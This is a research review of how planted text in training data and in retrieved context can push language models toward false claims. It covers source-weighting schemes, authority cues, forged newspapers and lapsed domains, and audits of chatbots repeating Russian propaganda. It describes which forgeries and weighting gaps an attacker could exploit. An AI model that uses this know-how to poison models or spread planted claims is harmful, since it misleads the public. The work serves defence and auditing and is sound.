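|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters, base model | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, chatbot model |
| Mark of the source | One fixed string at the start of each definition | Names that vary from document to document |
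| Where the model could learn how reliable the mark was | A training stage designed to teach it | Only its earlier training |
| Text for each new claim | One short definition, repeated 10 times | About 40,000 documents |
| Sources compared | Good record and bad record | Famous, invented and none |

The last row matters most. Slocum and colleagues did not include a source that the model had learned to distrust. Their invented institutions were unfamiliar to the model, like the third tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that an unfamiliar source did not always do worse than a reliable one. Both sets of results would fit a model that discounts sources with a bad record and treats the rest about the same. That is only one reading, though, because the third tag did worse than the reliable one when the researchers merged the two stages.

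The amount of text may also have hidden an effect of the source. By 10,000 documents, Slocum and colleagues' models already showed a high rate of belief in the more plausible facts on the simpler tests, so with 40,000 there was little room for a better source to raise it. The lay-language version still lowered some scores, but a small advantage for famous names might not have shown up. The source could matter more when a campaign gets its claim into only a few hundred documents in a corpus.

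All the synthetic documents about a fact in the fine-tuning data also supported the same false story, so the model never had to choose between conflicting sources. On the web, a planted article usually appears alongside accurate ones. A better test would put two contradictory accounts into the same training data in equal numbers, attribute them to different kinds of source, and swap the attributions in a second run. It would also include sources with poor reputations and use much less text. If the model favored the account attributed to the same kind of source in both runs, that would be direct evidence that models give some sources more weight during training.

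Analysts assessing a campaign currently have little reason to count one article from an imitation newspaper as equal to several from an anonymous blog once they are all in a training corpus. Imitating a newspaper may still help an article get into the corpus, because quality filters favour certain styles.

### Formal style and web addresses

Only the lay-language result directly concerns formal style in training, and it is ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues conclude that technical marks of authority may have a marginal effect. They also found that documents in realistic formats implanted beliefs better than the same amount of plain expository text. This might be because the formats resemble the model's pretraining data, or because articles, textbooks and papers present a claim in more varied ways.

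A web address is more like the tags than style is, because it is the same string on every page of a site. Most training text doesn't include its address, even when the corpus records it separately, but a developer can put it before each document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite similar work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in which putting a fixed string before useful documents made a model better at answering questions about them. However, "useful" there meant that documents about the subject were frequent, not that they agreed with other text. The result therefore suggests that a model can learn from a label which documents to absorb, but not that it can use one to tell true documents from false ones.

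If address labels did teach a model to trust some sources more than others, the model would be less likely to favour a cloned newspaper, which can copy an outlet's prose but not its real address. But a false sentence planted in a genuine Wikipedia article would carry Wikipedia's address, so the model might trust it more. Whether the labels protect a model on balance depends on how often planted text gets into trusted sources.

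### Authority cues in the question

The effect of apparent authority is much easier to show when the claim is in the model's input. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions with and without a short note saying that, according to "the verified source", a particular wrong answer was correct. In seven of the models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without it. The eighth, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't give more wrong answers with the note.

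In all five models with public weights, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" changed the most, although the two wordings in between didn't always rank in order. Each version named the same wrong answer, so the difference came from how authoritative the note sounded. In most models, the source also influenced answers more than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Kumar and Chopra conclude that training a model not to defer to users won't necessarily stop it from deferring to sources.

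The researchers also looked for the cause inside three of the models, and found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when a source endorsed an answer. When they removed this pattern while the model was answering, agreement with incorrect sources fell by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points. Removing the corresponding pattern for a user's endorsement had a far smaller effect on these prompts. This shows that a model's response to sources can be partly separate from its response to users, and the model must have learned it in training.

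These results do not show that the same models absorb "verified" claims more strongly during training. The note changed how the models used a sentence in their context, but it did not change their weights. Chatbots may follow such a note because developers train them to use the documents they retrieve, whereas pretraining does not instruct a model to rely on any text.

Misleading input can also work without any sign of authority. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Models were harder to mislead about a fact when they also knew related facts. Under pressure from other agents, the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5, fell by 16.0 points on the 35% of questions where its related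 knowledge was strongest and by 25.7 points on the 35% where it was weakest. Models should therefore be more likely to accept a planted claim if its subject is obscure, even if the source is unimpressive.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item. In the first of three studies, the model gave a wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when that code appeared in the result of a database lookup, but never when it appeared only in an earlier assistant message. The difference recurred in a second run, but the rate for lookups dropped to 7 of 24.

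When Bronder changed the setup, the model also adopted wrong codes from plain text, so its earlier errors no longer looked like deference to retrieved records. He announced two records in advance, one a lookup result and the other plain text, and placed both in the user's final message. The model adopted the wrong code in all 60 trials when the plain text contained it, and in 57 of 60 when the lookup result did. In the first study, labelling the record as unchecked had not reduced the errors, and the model gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials.

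The task was artificial and involved only one model, but it resembled a data void. In a data void, an imitation newspaper may have little advantage over a personal website, as Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking also suggests. A source's apparent authority is more likely to matter when a chatbot has several pages to choose from.

### Preferences between named sources

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models choose between sources. The researchers gave each model two news stories with the same content but different outlet labels and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and products, and controlled for the order of the two items. A model with no preference between sources would have chosen each about equally often.

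Several models consistently favoured certain sources, and the larger ones had stronger preferences. Where preferences were strong, models ranked the sources similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because developers train on much of the same web text. The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but 19% for papers on computer vision. Telling models to ignore the source had little effect.

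Some models recognised an outlet by its web address or social media handle as well as by its name. This recognition seems to depend on how closely the strings resemble each other. One small OpenAI model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such gaps with deceptive names. A clone with an address close to the real outlet's might therefore benefit from the outlet's reputation, unlike an invented title such as the "Flagstaff Post".

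Real search results differ in content as well as source. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let 12 models run live searches for products, hotels and scientific papers. A separate model, which was not shown the sources, judged how well each result met the request. They then looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the searching model chose only one of the two. When the worse result came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it tended to avoid, it chose the worse result 68% of the time in the median case. When the sources were reversed, it chose the worse result only 2% of the time. When it had no clear preference between the sources, the figure was 19%.

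Song and colleagues isolated the effect of a source's name by swapping the source labels on items while keeping the titles and content fixed. In every type of search, every model chose the same item more often when it had a preferred source's label. This is the clearest evidence that an imitator could gain from a name alone. However, the searches concerned shopping, travel and papers, and the study measured which items the models selected, not whether they accepted a false claim.

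Song and colleagues also produced such a preference deliberately, using a common training method that shows a model pairs of answers and rewards the better one. When one source accompanied the better answer more often, the model learned to prefer that source. Balancing the pairs weakened an existing preference. As with the reliable tag, a source's record during training changed how the model later treated it.

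But at the later stage, Song and colleagues' models chose between items in their input, while Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model was still learning new claims. A model could prefer a medical journal because many web pages describe the journal as prestigious, even if it absorbed the journal's own articles no more strongly than other text.

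## When weighting by source reliability protects a model and when it exposes it

*Reliability weighting* means adjusting how much a text influences a model by how reliable its source seems. A developer can do this with rules, for example by training on some documents several times and leaving others out, or the model may learn to do it. This can help protect a model against planted text by giving a known propaganda site very little influence, but a forged article that passes as the work of a reliable source gets extra influence.

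### A simple additive model

Earlier research offers two accounts of how models deal with contradictions in their training data, which Slocum and colleagues mention as background to their experiments. A model may go by how often each claim appears, or by how trustworthy its sources look. A simple model can combine the two. Every document has a weight, and the pull of a claim is the sum of the weights of the documents that assert it:

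false share = pull of the false claim / (pull of the false claim + pull of the true claim)

If every weight is 1, this is the same as the frequency formula, F / (F + T). The model is only an illustration, and the weights below are invented.

Suppose there are 500 true reports of an event, and each document is given a weight of 5 if its source is trusted, 1 if ordinary, and 0.01 if distrusted. A weight of 5 is plausible, since *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the top pages are repeated seven times, though for their quality rather than their reliability.

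| Campaign | Where the true reports appear | False share without weighting | Pull of false and true claims with weighting | False share with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 flooded pages, all distrusted | Ordinary outlets | 95% | 100 and 500 | 17% |
| 300 forgeries, half trusted and half distrusted | Ordinary outlets | 37.5% | 751.5 and 500 | 60% |
| 300 forgeries, half trusted and half distrusted | Trusted outlets | 37.5% | 751.5 and 2,500 | 23% |

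Weighting works very well against the flood, leaving its 10,000 pages with no more influence than 20 trusted articles. It backfires when the true reports are in ordinary outlets and half of the 300 forgeries pass as trusted, because the 150 that pass count as much as 750 ordinary articles. That outweighs the benefit of catching the other 150. When the true reports are in trusted outlets, they get the same boost as the forgeries that pass, and weighting helps again.

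The odds of the false version against the true one show what decides the result:

weighted odds = (F / T) × (average weight of false documents / average weight of true documents)

Weighting raises the false share whenever false documents have a higher average weight than true ones, regardless of how many there are of each. With these weights, if the true reports are in ordinary outlets, that happens once about 20% of the forgeries pass as trusted. If all the true reports are in trusted outlets, weighting can't raise the false share even if every forgery passes, because no document weighs more than 5.

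The exposure in this example comes entirely from boosting trusted sources. If the developer only discounted distrusted documents and left trusted ones at a weight of 1, the false share would still be 17% for the flood and would fall to 23% for the forgeries, wherever the true reports appeared. Boosting helps when forgeries pass as ordinary pages and the true reports are in trusted outlets. It would then cut the false share from 37.5% to 11%, while discounting alone would not change it.

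### Local news, small languages and data voids

True reports are most likely to be in ordinary outlets when the subject is local. For example, only one small newspaper may cover a dispute over a town's water supply. If the people who compile reliability ratings have never heard of the newspaper, its reports get a weight of 1, while an imitation of a national newspaper may pass as trusted. The same can happen to the whole press of a country whose language has few speakers.

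Models also have less knowledge of their own to rely on in such places. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers. On World Bank statistics, the models were nearly twice as accurate about members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as about other countries. Across all the question sets, models made better use of outside claims where they were already more accurate.

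A complete data void contains no true reports, so the false share is 100% whatever the weights. Weighting matters only once corrections appear. If small sites publish the first 50 corrections to the 300 forgeries in the example, weighting raises the false share from 86% to 94%. An official denial, like the Danish Defence Command's in the Jepp Hansen case, might have a weight of 5, which would make it count only as much as five ordinary articles.

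### Where measured results differ

The additive model assumes that each extra document adds the same pull, but the effect can appear only after many documents and then level off. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a false fact, and the models usually began to accept it between 2,000 and 10,000. On that evidence, 300 forgeries might have no visible effect even if half of them had a weight of 5. Graf and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in already heavily repeated text made almost no difference, so the 95% for an unweighted flood is probably too high.

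Repeating a document five times also doesn't always have the same effect as adding five distinct documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the length of training constant and compared many distinct documents with fewer documents repeated more often. For the more plausible facts, repetition worked about as well. For one of the most implausible, agreement with the false fact in open-ended questions fell from 80% with 40,000 distinct documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones. A developer who boosts trusted sources by repeating them may therefore help a plausible forgery more than an implausible one.

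The additive model also leaves out a claim's plausibility. It assumes large differences between sources, but Slocum and colleagues did not find such differences when they changed the institutions named in their documents. The large weights in the example are therefore more realistic for rules a developer imposes than for trust a model learns.

### Lists of domains

When a developer weights text by its domain, a clone of *Le Monde* normally gets only the weight of an unlisted site. To get a trusted site's weight, an adversary has to take over the site, get a false claim past its editors or post in its comment section. Graf and colleagues tested Dolma 3's filters with planted comments. The filters include blocklists of web addresses, but those can't remove a hostile comment from a page on an acceptable site. If a developer also gave trusted sites extra weight, a comment on one of them would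 get that weight too.

Mistakes in a list are fairly easy to find, since anyone with access to it can look up a domain, and a badly rated outlet can complain. Ashkinaze and colleagues used news-site ratings that combine the judgements of several organisations, which broadly agreed. Missing domains are a more serious problem, especially with a network like Pravda that keeps adding new ones. If one in ten of the 10,000 flooded pages came from domains not yet on the list, the false share would be 69% instead of 17%.

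Lists handle changes of ownership badly because the domain name stays the same. Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders can buy lapsed domains that datasets still rely on, and a buyer would also inherit the domain's weight until someone updated the list. In the example, 150 false articles on one trusted site under a new owner would do as much harm as 150 successful forgeries on different sites. The list needs to record the dates each rating covers, so that articles from before the sale keep their weight and later ones lose it. When a trusted site is hacked, the false pages may be online for only a few hours, so the list will probably never reflect the change.

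### Classifiers that judge form

An attacker who writes well can fool a classifier that rates the text alone, even without access to a trusted domain. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found the preference for Wikipedia-style text in all 26 subject areas they compared, and it isn't limited to English. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that the highest-rated pages were well structured and informative, while the lowest-rated were badly written or had little content.

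These classifiers therefore protect a model from a flood of badly translated text, but they can discount true reports by people who write badly. An eyewitness's rough blog post might get less weight than a fluent false report about the same event. In a small language with few professional news sites, false documents could as a result get a higher average weight than true ones.

Some developers make reliability an explicit criterion when selecting training data. For *Gaperon*, a set of French and English models, the developers had a language model rate 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, with factual reliability and the use of credible sources as one criterion. They trained a small classifier on these ratings and used its scores to filter and weight documents. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 75%, but this measures agreement with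 the language model's ratings, not factual accuracy. A classifier that sees only the text can detect citations but can't check that the cited sources exist. The second bixonimania preprint, for instance, cited studies that didn't exist.

Developers have a practical reason to boost well-rated pages instead of just removing bad ones. In *Olmo 3*'s tests on models with 1 billion parameters, repeating better pages more often consistently gave better results than simple filtering. The tests measured general performance, not whether the boosted pages were true.

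Other automatic signs of quality can reward flooding. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes giving web documents more weight if they have more duplicates, from a weight of 3 for two to five duplicates to 10 for more than 1,000. This limits the effect of a flood of identical pages, because more than 1,000 copies count as only ten. But planted text copied that often gets ten times the weight of a true report that appeared once. Less than 0.01% of the training mix came from web documents with more than 1,000 duplicates, so the highest weight affected very little text.

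A classifier's mistakes are harder to notice than a wrong entry in a list, because they are spread over individual pages. Someone can find them by comparing the scores of true and false articles on the same subject. A change of ownership doesn't affect the score, so the new owner of a respected newspaper gets no extra weight from its name. However, false articles published under the new owner will score as highly as the old articles if they are equally well written.

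### Trust that the model has learned

If a model has learned which sources to trust, an adversary has to imitate the features the model associates with them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) with invented sources, such as newspapers and government agencies in fictional places. They gave 13 open models two tables that differed on one detail of a fictional person, event or organisation, and measured which answer each model assigned the higher probability. Most of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models couldn't have known any of these sources from training, so a name that sounded official was enough to influence which answer they preferred.

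Despite this preference, all 13 models favoured a social media user's table over the government's when the researchers showed the user's table twice and the government's once. In the additive model, that would mean a government source had less than twice the weight of a social media user. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect, which suggests that the models responded to repeated text rather than to independent support.

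Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models hardly distinguish between reliable and unreliable news sites. They asked each question, told the model that a particular site gave a different number, and asked again. Across 132 real sites, how far the model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and only 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at resisting claims that took them further from the truth, but no better at judging sources. In extra tests on two models, presenting the claim as a verified search result made little difference.

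The two studies are compatible because Schuster and colleagues compared different types of source, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with one another. A model may give a newspaper more weight than an anonymous user but give a dishonest newspaper almost as much as an honest one. An invented newspaper could then get extra weight by looking like a newspaper, even without a good reputation. Both experiments put the claims in the prompt, so they don't show how much weight models give to sources during training.

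Errors in learned trust are hard to find because a model has no explicit list of trusted sources to inspect. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated moderately with expert ratings (0.41), but the models only partly followed their own ratings. Khan and colleagues also found that a model's stated source preferences can differ from its actual choices. Two of the models they tested were derived from the same Llama model through different further training, and their preferences differed markedly. An auditor therefore has to test each version of a model in conditions close to normal use.

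Learned trust is also slow to adapt when an outlet is sold. A model trained before the sale may still favor text that carries the outlet's name, and later text about the sale may not be enough to change that. The developer can train the model further to weaken this preference, but that would also affect the outlet's old, accurate articles.

Crowdsourcing research provides a rough analogy for what can go wrong when software learns whom to trust from agreement between sources. Some systems combine answers from many workers by taking a weighted average, and then give more weight to workers whose answers are close to that average:

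worker's weight = log(total deviation of all workers / this worker's deviation)

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, added malicious workers whose answers stayed within the range of the honest ones. In a task rating the emotion in texts from -100 to 100, making 10% of the workers malicious produced an average squared error of 93.69, or a typical shift of just under 10 points, even though honest workers were still the majority for every text. *RobustFed* (2021) cites a comparison in which methods based on probabilistic models or neural networks were generally more robust on yes-or-no tasks. Language models don't use the formula that Fang, Sun and colleagues attacked, but websites copy one another far more than independent workers do, so agreement between websites is probably an even less reliable guide than agreement between workers.

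### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment seems to have varied reliability weighting and authority mimicry together during training. Schuster and colleagues come closest, but they studied text in the prompt rather than in training data. They also fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%. The model's answers then depended more on the source label and less on the number of copies, which should help against flooding. They did not test what happened when the label was false.

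To settle the question, researchers could train small models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with reports about invented people and companies. Each invented fact would have a true and a false version, and the researchers would swap them in a second run in case one was more believable. They would compare four conditions: no weighting, weighting by a domain list, weighting by a classifier that scores documents on their form, and no weighting but a web address before each document. In the fourth condition, the outlets would need a record of true or false reports on other subjects so that the model could learn which outlets are reliable.

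For each kind of weighting, some models would be trained on flooded pages and others on forgeries, with the true reports in either ordinary or trusted outlets. The researchers would also vary the share of forgeries that passed as trusted. They would need pilot runs to find an amount of planted text that changes some answers but not all of them. The main measure should be how often the models give the false answer in their own words, before and after instruction tuning.

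With weights of 5, 1 and 0.01, the additive model predicts that weighting will start to increase false answers when about a fifth of the forgeries pass as trusted, but only if the true reports are in ordinary outlets. If this increase didn't appear even with a domain list, the additive model would be a poor guide to training. If the increase appeared with the list but not with web addresses alone, the risk would come mainly from weights that developers impose and much less from trust that models learn.

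## Auditing chatbots for planted claims

An audit puts a fixed set of questions to one or more chatbots and scores the answers. Auditors don't need access to training data, so almost anyone can run one. Since early 2025, journalists, academics, think tanks and a NATO-accredited research centre have audited chatbots for Russian claims and Russian sources, and their headline rates range from 5% to 71%. The chatbots differ, and the auditors also made very different choices about which claims to test, how to word the questions and what to count as a failure.

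### The dispute over NewsGuard's 33%

In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. According to Axios, it tested 15 of the at least 207 false claims that it had counted on Pravda's sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that 48.2% of the answers identified the claim as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. These percentages are consistent with 450 answers, the total if NewsGuard asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways. Its audits typically use an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malign prompt written as if by someone who wants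 to spread it.

On 22 April, researchers at Manchester, Bern and King's College London put 13 questions to four chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*). They adapted five questions from NewsGuard's report, such as whether President Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social. Three were about well-known claims that the press had thoroughly debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were about claims in Pravda's stories that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked, such as the claim that the Pentagon runs 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers ran four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for 416 answers in total.

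Only 21 of the answers, or 5%, supported the false claim, the figure that the University of Technology Sydney commentary cited against the grooming theory. The chatbots linked to a Pravda site in 34 answers, or 8%. In four of those 34, the chatbot used the link to support the claim. In 20, it warned that the claim was unverified or connected the claim with disinformation, though it named Pravda itself as a disinformation outlet only once. In the remaining ten, it presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a fabricated story more credit than it deserves.

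Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. The last criticism is hard to assess. NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that identified disinformation, but without the answers nobody can check how it classified those that both repeated and flagged a claim. The criticism of the prompts' wording has some support. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, relays reporting by the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that NewsGuard confirmed it had written its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood.

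Wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. In a later audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, hostile wording roughly doubled the rate at which chatbots cited Russian sources. Citation rate is a different measure, but wording would have to have a much larger effect to produce a sixfold gap. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues left out, and the companies had almost seven weeks between the two tests to react to NewsGuard's report. The report also gave chatbots with search a reliable source to find, so auditors who reuse a published claim can expect chatbots to handle it better over time.

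Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues call their Manchester–Bern study preliminary, and it has its own weaknesses. The 416 answers contain much less information than 416 independent answers would, because most came from asking the same chatbot the same question again. With 13 questions and four chatbots, there were 52 different pairings. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that all 34 Pravda links came from five of them. Four of the five involved Copilot and produced 28 links, and the other involved Grok and produced six. On three of the questions, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight sessions.

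The researchers attribute the Pravda links to data voids because none of the three questions about well-known claims produced any. But three questions are very few. Five of the 13 questions produced Pravda links, and if those five had been picked at random, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them concerned a well-known claim. The researchers' regression finds a significant difference between the obscure questions and the well-known ones (p < 0.05), but it treats all 416 answers as independent observations, although repeated answers to a question were often the same.

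The false answers and the Pravda links also mostly came from different chatbots. The published percentages imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, yet it never linked to Pravda. The researchers doubt that the chatbots made things up, because they found no invented web addresses and several chatbots gave the same false answers. Their doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't explain where Gemini got its answers. The evidence for data voids concerns the links much more than the false answers.

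### Choosing claims and wording questions

Chatbots are more likely to fail on claims that only a propagandist has written about than on claims that newspapers have widely debunked. An auditor can't use either kind to measure how chatbots answer questions about politics in general. That requires starting from questions that people actually ask, and only AI companies have good records of those.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports ISD's audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, which used topics instead of specific false claims. For each of five topics related to the war in Ukraine, ISD wrote a neutral question, a biased one that assumed a pro-Russian view and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support such a view. On peace talks, for example, the neutral question was about the main obstacles to peace and the biased one was about why Ukraine was refusing to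 end the war. ISD translated the 15 questions from English into Spanish, French, German and Italian and put all five versions to each chatbot, collecting 300 answers.

Nearly 18% of the chatbot answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. ISD counted official Russian channels, state media and covert sites as such sources, but found only two links to Pravda. It counted citations and did not score whether the answers were false. A chatbot can cite RT without saying anything untrue, for example when answering a malicious question that asked for examples of Ukraine forcibly conscripting men. Ridl, an online journal about Russia, described the 18% as answers with "traces of pro-Kremlin narratives" or links to such sources, which is broader than what ISD measured.

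Demos, a British think tank, took its claims from a single outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The Foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it, and the EU and the United States have both sanctioned it. According to Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت*, the Demos researchers extracted 50 claims from ten of the Foundation's articles and turned them into 600 questions in English, French and German. Five models each answered every question once, for a total of 3,000 answers. The claims included a story that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products.

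*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers served the operation's purpose, meaning that they either endorsed the Foundation's material or presented it as a legitimate part of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the claim without warning users about the sanctioned source, and about 52% rejected or debunked it. Counting the 30.9% as failures would raise the failure rate to 47.5%, while counting only endorsements would lower it below 16.6%.

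Al Jazeera reports that GPT-4.1 Mini lent the Foundation credibility most often, at a rate of 12%. The 12% figure must be a narrower measure than the 16.6%, because the highest rate among five models can't be lower than their average.

flyingpenguin objects that the Demos researchers wrote all the questions themselves, so the result shows how models respond to leading questions about invented stories. Since the audit was about how models handle this outlet's claims, that is a fair way to find a vulnerability, but 16.6% says little about how often the public sees such answers. The blog also disputes Miller's evidence that the Foundation configured its sites for AI. He reports that 98% of the pages Demos examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. According to flyingpenguin, a standard WordPress plugin adds that permission by default, and it also appears on Demos's own release page. If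 so, the 98% is poor evidence of deliberate targeting.

### Language, place and search

The largest audit so far found that the language of the question greatly affected the answers. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) studied Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026 for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom COE) in Riga. They asked 54 questions in Russian, English and Latvian over ten weeks and collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, about 28 from each assistant to each question in each language.

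Of the Russian-language answers, 34.6% cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% of the English answers and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the rate was higher in Russian than in Latvian on 52 of the 54 questions. A few unusual questions therefore can't account for the difference.

The researchers ran a similar audit of Sweden's election, covering 13,476 answers in five languages. Hostile-state sources appeared in 20.9% of the Russian-language answers and 0.1% of the Swedish ones. ISD had found that language made little difference, but it did not test Russian. Auditors who test only in English or other western European languages may therefore miss the users who see the most Russian state material.

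Location can also affect answers, because search engines tailor results to it. In Alyukov and colleagues' data, the odds that an answer cited a Russian state-controlled source were less than half as high in Manchester as in Bern, although the questions were identical and in English. ISD used virtual private networks to connect from countries where people speak the language of each question. This resembles ordinary use, but an auditor who changes the language and the country together can't tell which one changed the answer.

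Auditors also have to decide whether to test a raw model or the product the public uses. Demos tested GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, among others. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that OpenAI replied that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini and had offered it only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model from Vibe Work, its finished assistant. These objections limit what the audit shows about ChatGPT or Mistral's assistant, though other companies may have built their own products on the raw models.

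An audit run with search on shows what a chatbot tells users, but not whether it drew on training data or search results. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that Pravda was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported this as a finding about training data, which NewsGuard's audit could not establish. Turning search off is the first step towards separating the two sources, but it also changes the product the auditor is testing.

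Even with search on, the visible links can be incomplete. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates news sites for disinformation risk, found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. GDI's researchers therefore had to read the answers for mentions of sources. Counting only links would have understated the number of Russian sources Claude used and made comparisons with a chatbot that always shows its links unfair.

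Checking a chatbot's citations against a list of propaganda domains misses reposts, as it does when searching a training corpus. For example, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an RT article when asked the same question in Italian, Spanish and German.

### Repeats and scoring

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single answer can mislead an auditor. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russian state media reported that it had, but GDI found no mainstream coverage and maintains that it had not. The eight answers fell into four categories: no evidence found for the claim, the claim repeated with a warning, the claim attributed to the Russian Defence Ministry without comment, and the claim stated as fact.

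Other chatbots varied less between sessions. When Alyukov and colleagues compared sessions of the same chatbot, answers differed in whether they supported the false claim in only 3% to 4% of cases for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, but in 17% for Gemini. An auditor can run a pilot to measure how much a chatbot varies, then decide how many repeats to run.

Repeats can't make up for a small number of questions, though. They make the rate more precise for the questions in the audit, but an auditor needs more questions to see whether it holds for other claims. GDI scored 128 answers from each of two models. If it asked every question eight times, as it did with Volnoye, those answers cover only 16 questions. Demos asked 600 questions once each, which works for estimating an overall rate but can't show whether a particular answer was a fluke.

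The scoring rule can change a result more than any of these choices. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the chatbot attributed it to Moscow and warned that nobody had confirmed it. By that measure, Claude repeated 70% of the contested or false claims and Mistral 71%. But Claude presented the claim as true in only 28% of the answers that repeated one, compared with 48% for Mistral. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. How often a chatbot presents a claim as true is more relevant to whether a user comes away with a false belief than how often it repeats one.

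Scorers also have to classify sources. NATO's 34.6% includes sources that a hostile state influences as well as those it owns. Counting only state-owned sources lowers the rates to 17.8% in Russian, 6.6% in English and 1.4% in Latvian. The most frequently cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet operating in Latvia, which the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Readers could reasonably disagree with that judgment, but the gap between the languages remains when only state-owned sources are counted.

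Auditors can count sources more consistently than they can judge falsehoods, but they still need to read the answers. NATO's researchers found that answers to factual questions were mostly accurate. Claude, for example, cited Russia's Central Election Commission when describing Latvia's electoral system, though Latvian official sources publish the same information. Such a citation lends the source credibility even when the answer contains no falsehood, particularly if the answer doesn't identify the source. According to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, only 42 of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text.

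Alyukov and colleagues told the chatbots to answer yes or no, explain the answer and list sources with links, which left less room for scorers to disagree. Asking for sources may also have produced links that the chatbots would not have shown an ordinary user, so the 8% rate for Pravda applies to people who ask for sources.

### The audits side by side

| Audit | What it tested | Answers | What it counted | Rate |
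|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez for NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, ten chatbots | About 450 | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 questions in English, four chatbots | 416 | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| The same audit | The same questions | 416 | Linked to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas for ISD, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages, four chatbots | 300 | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
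| Miller for Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet, five models | 3,000 | Endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
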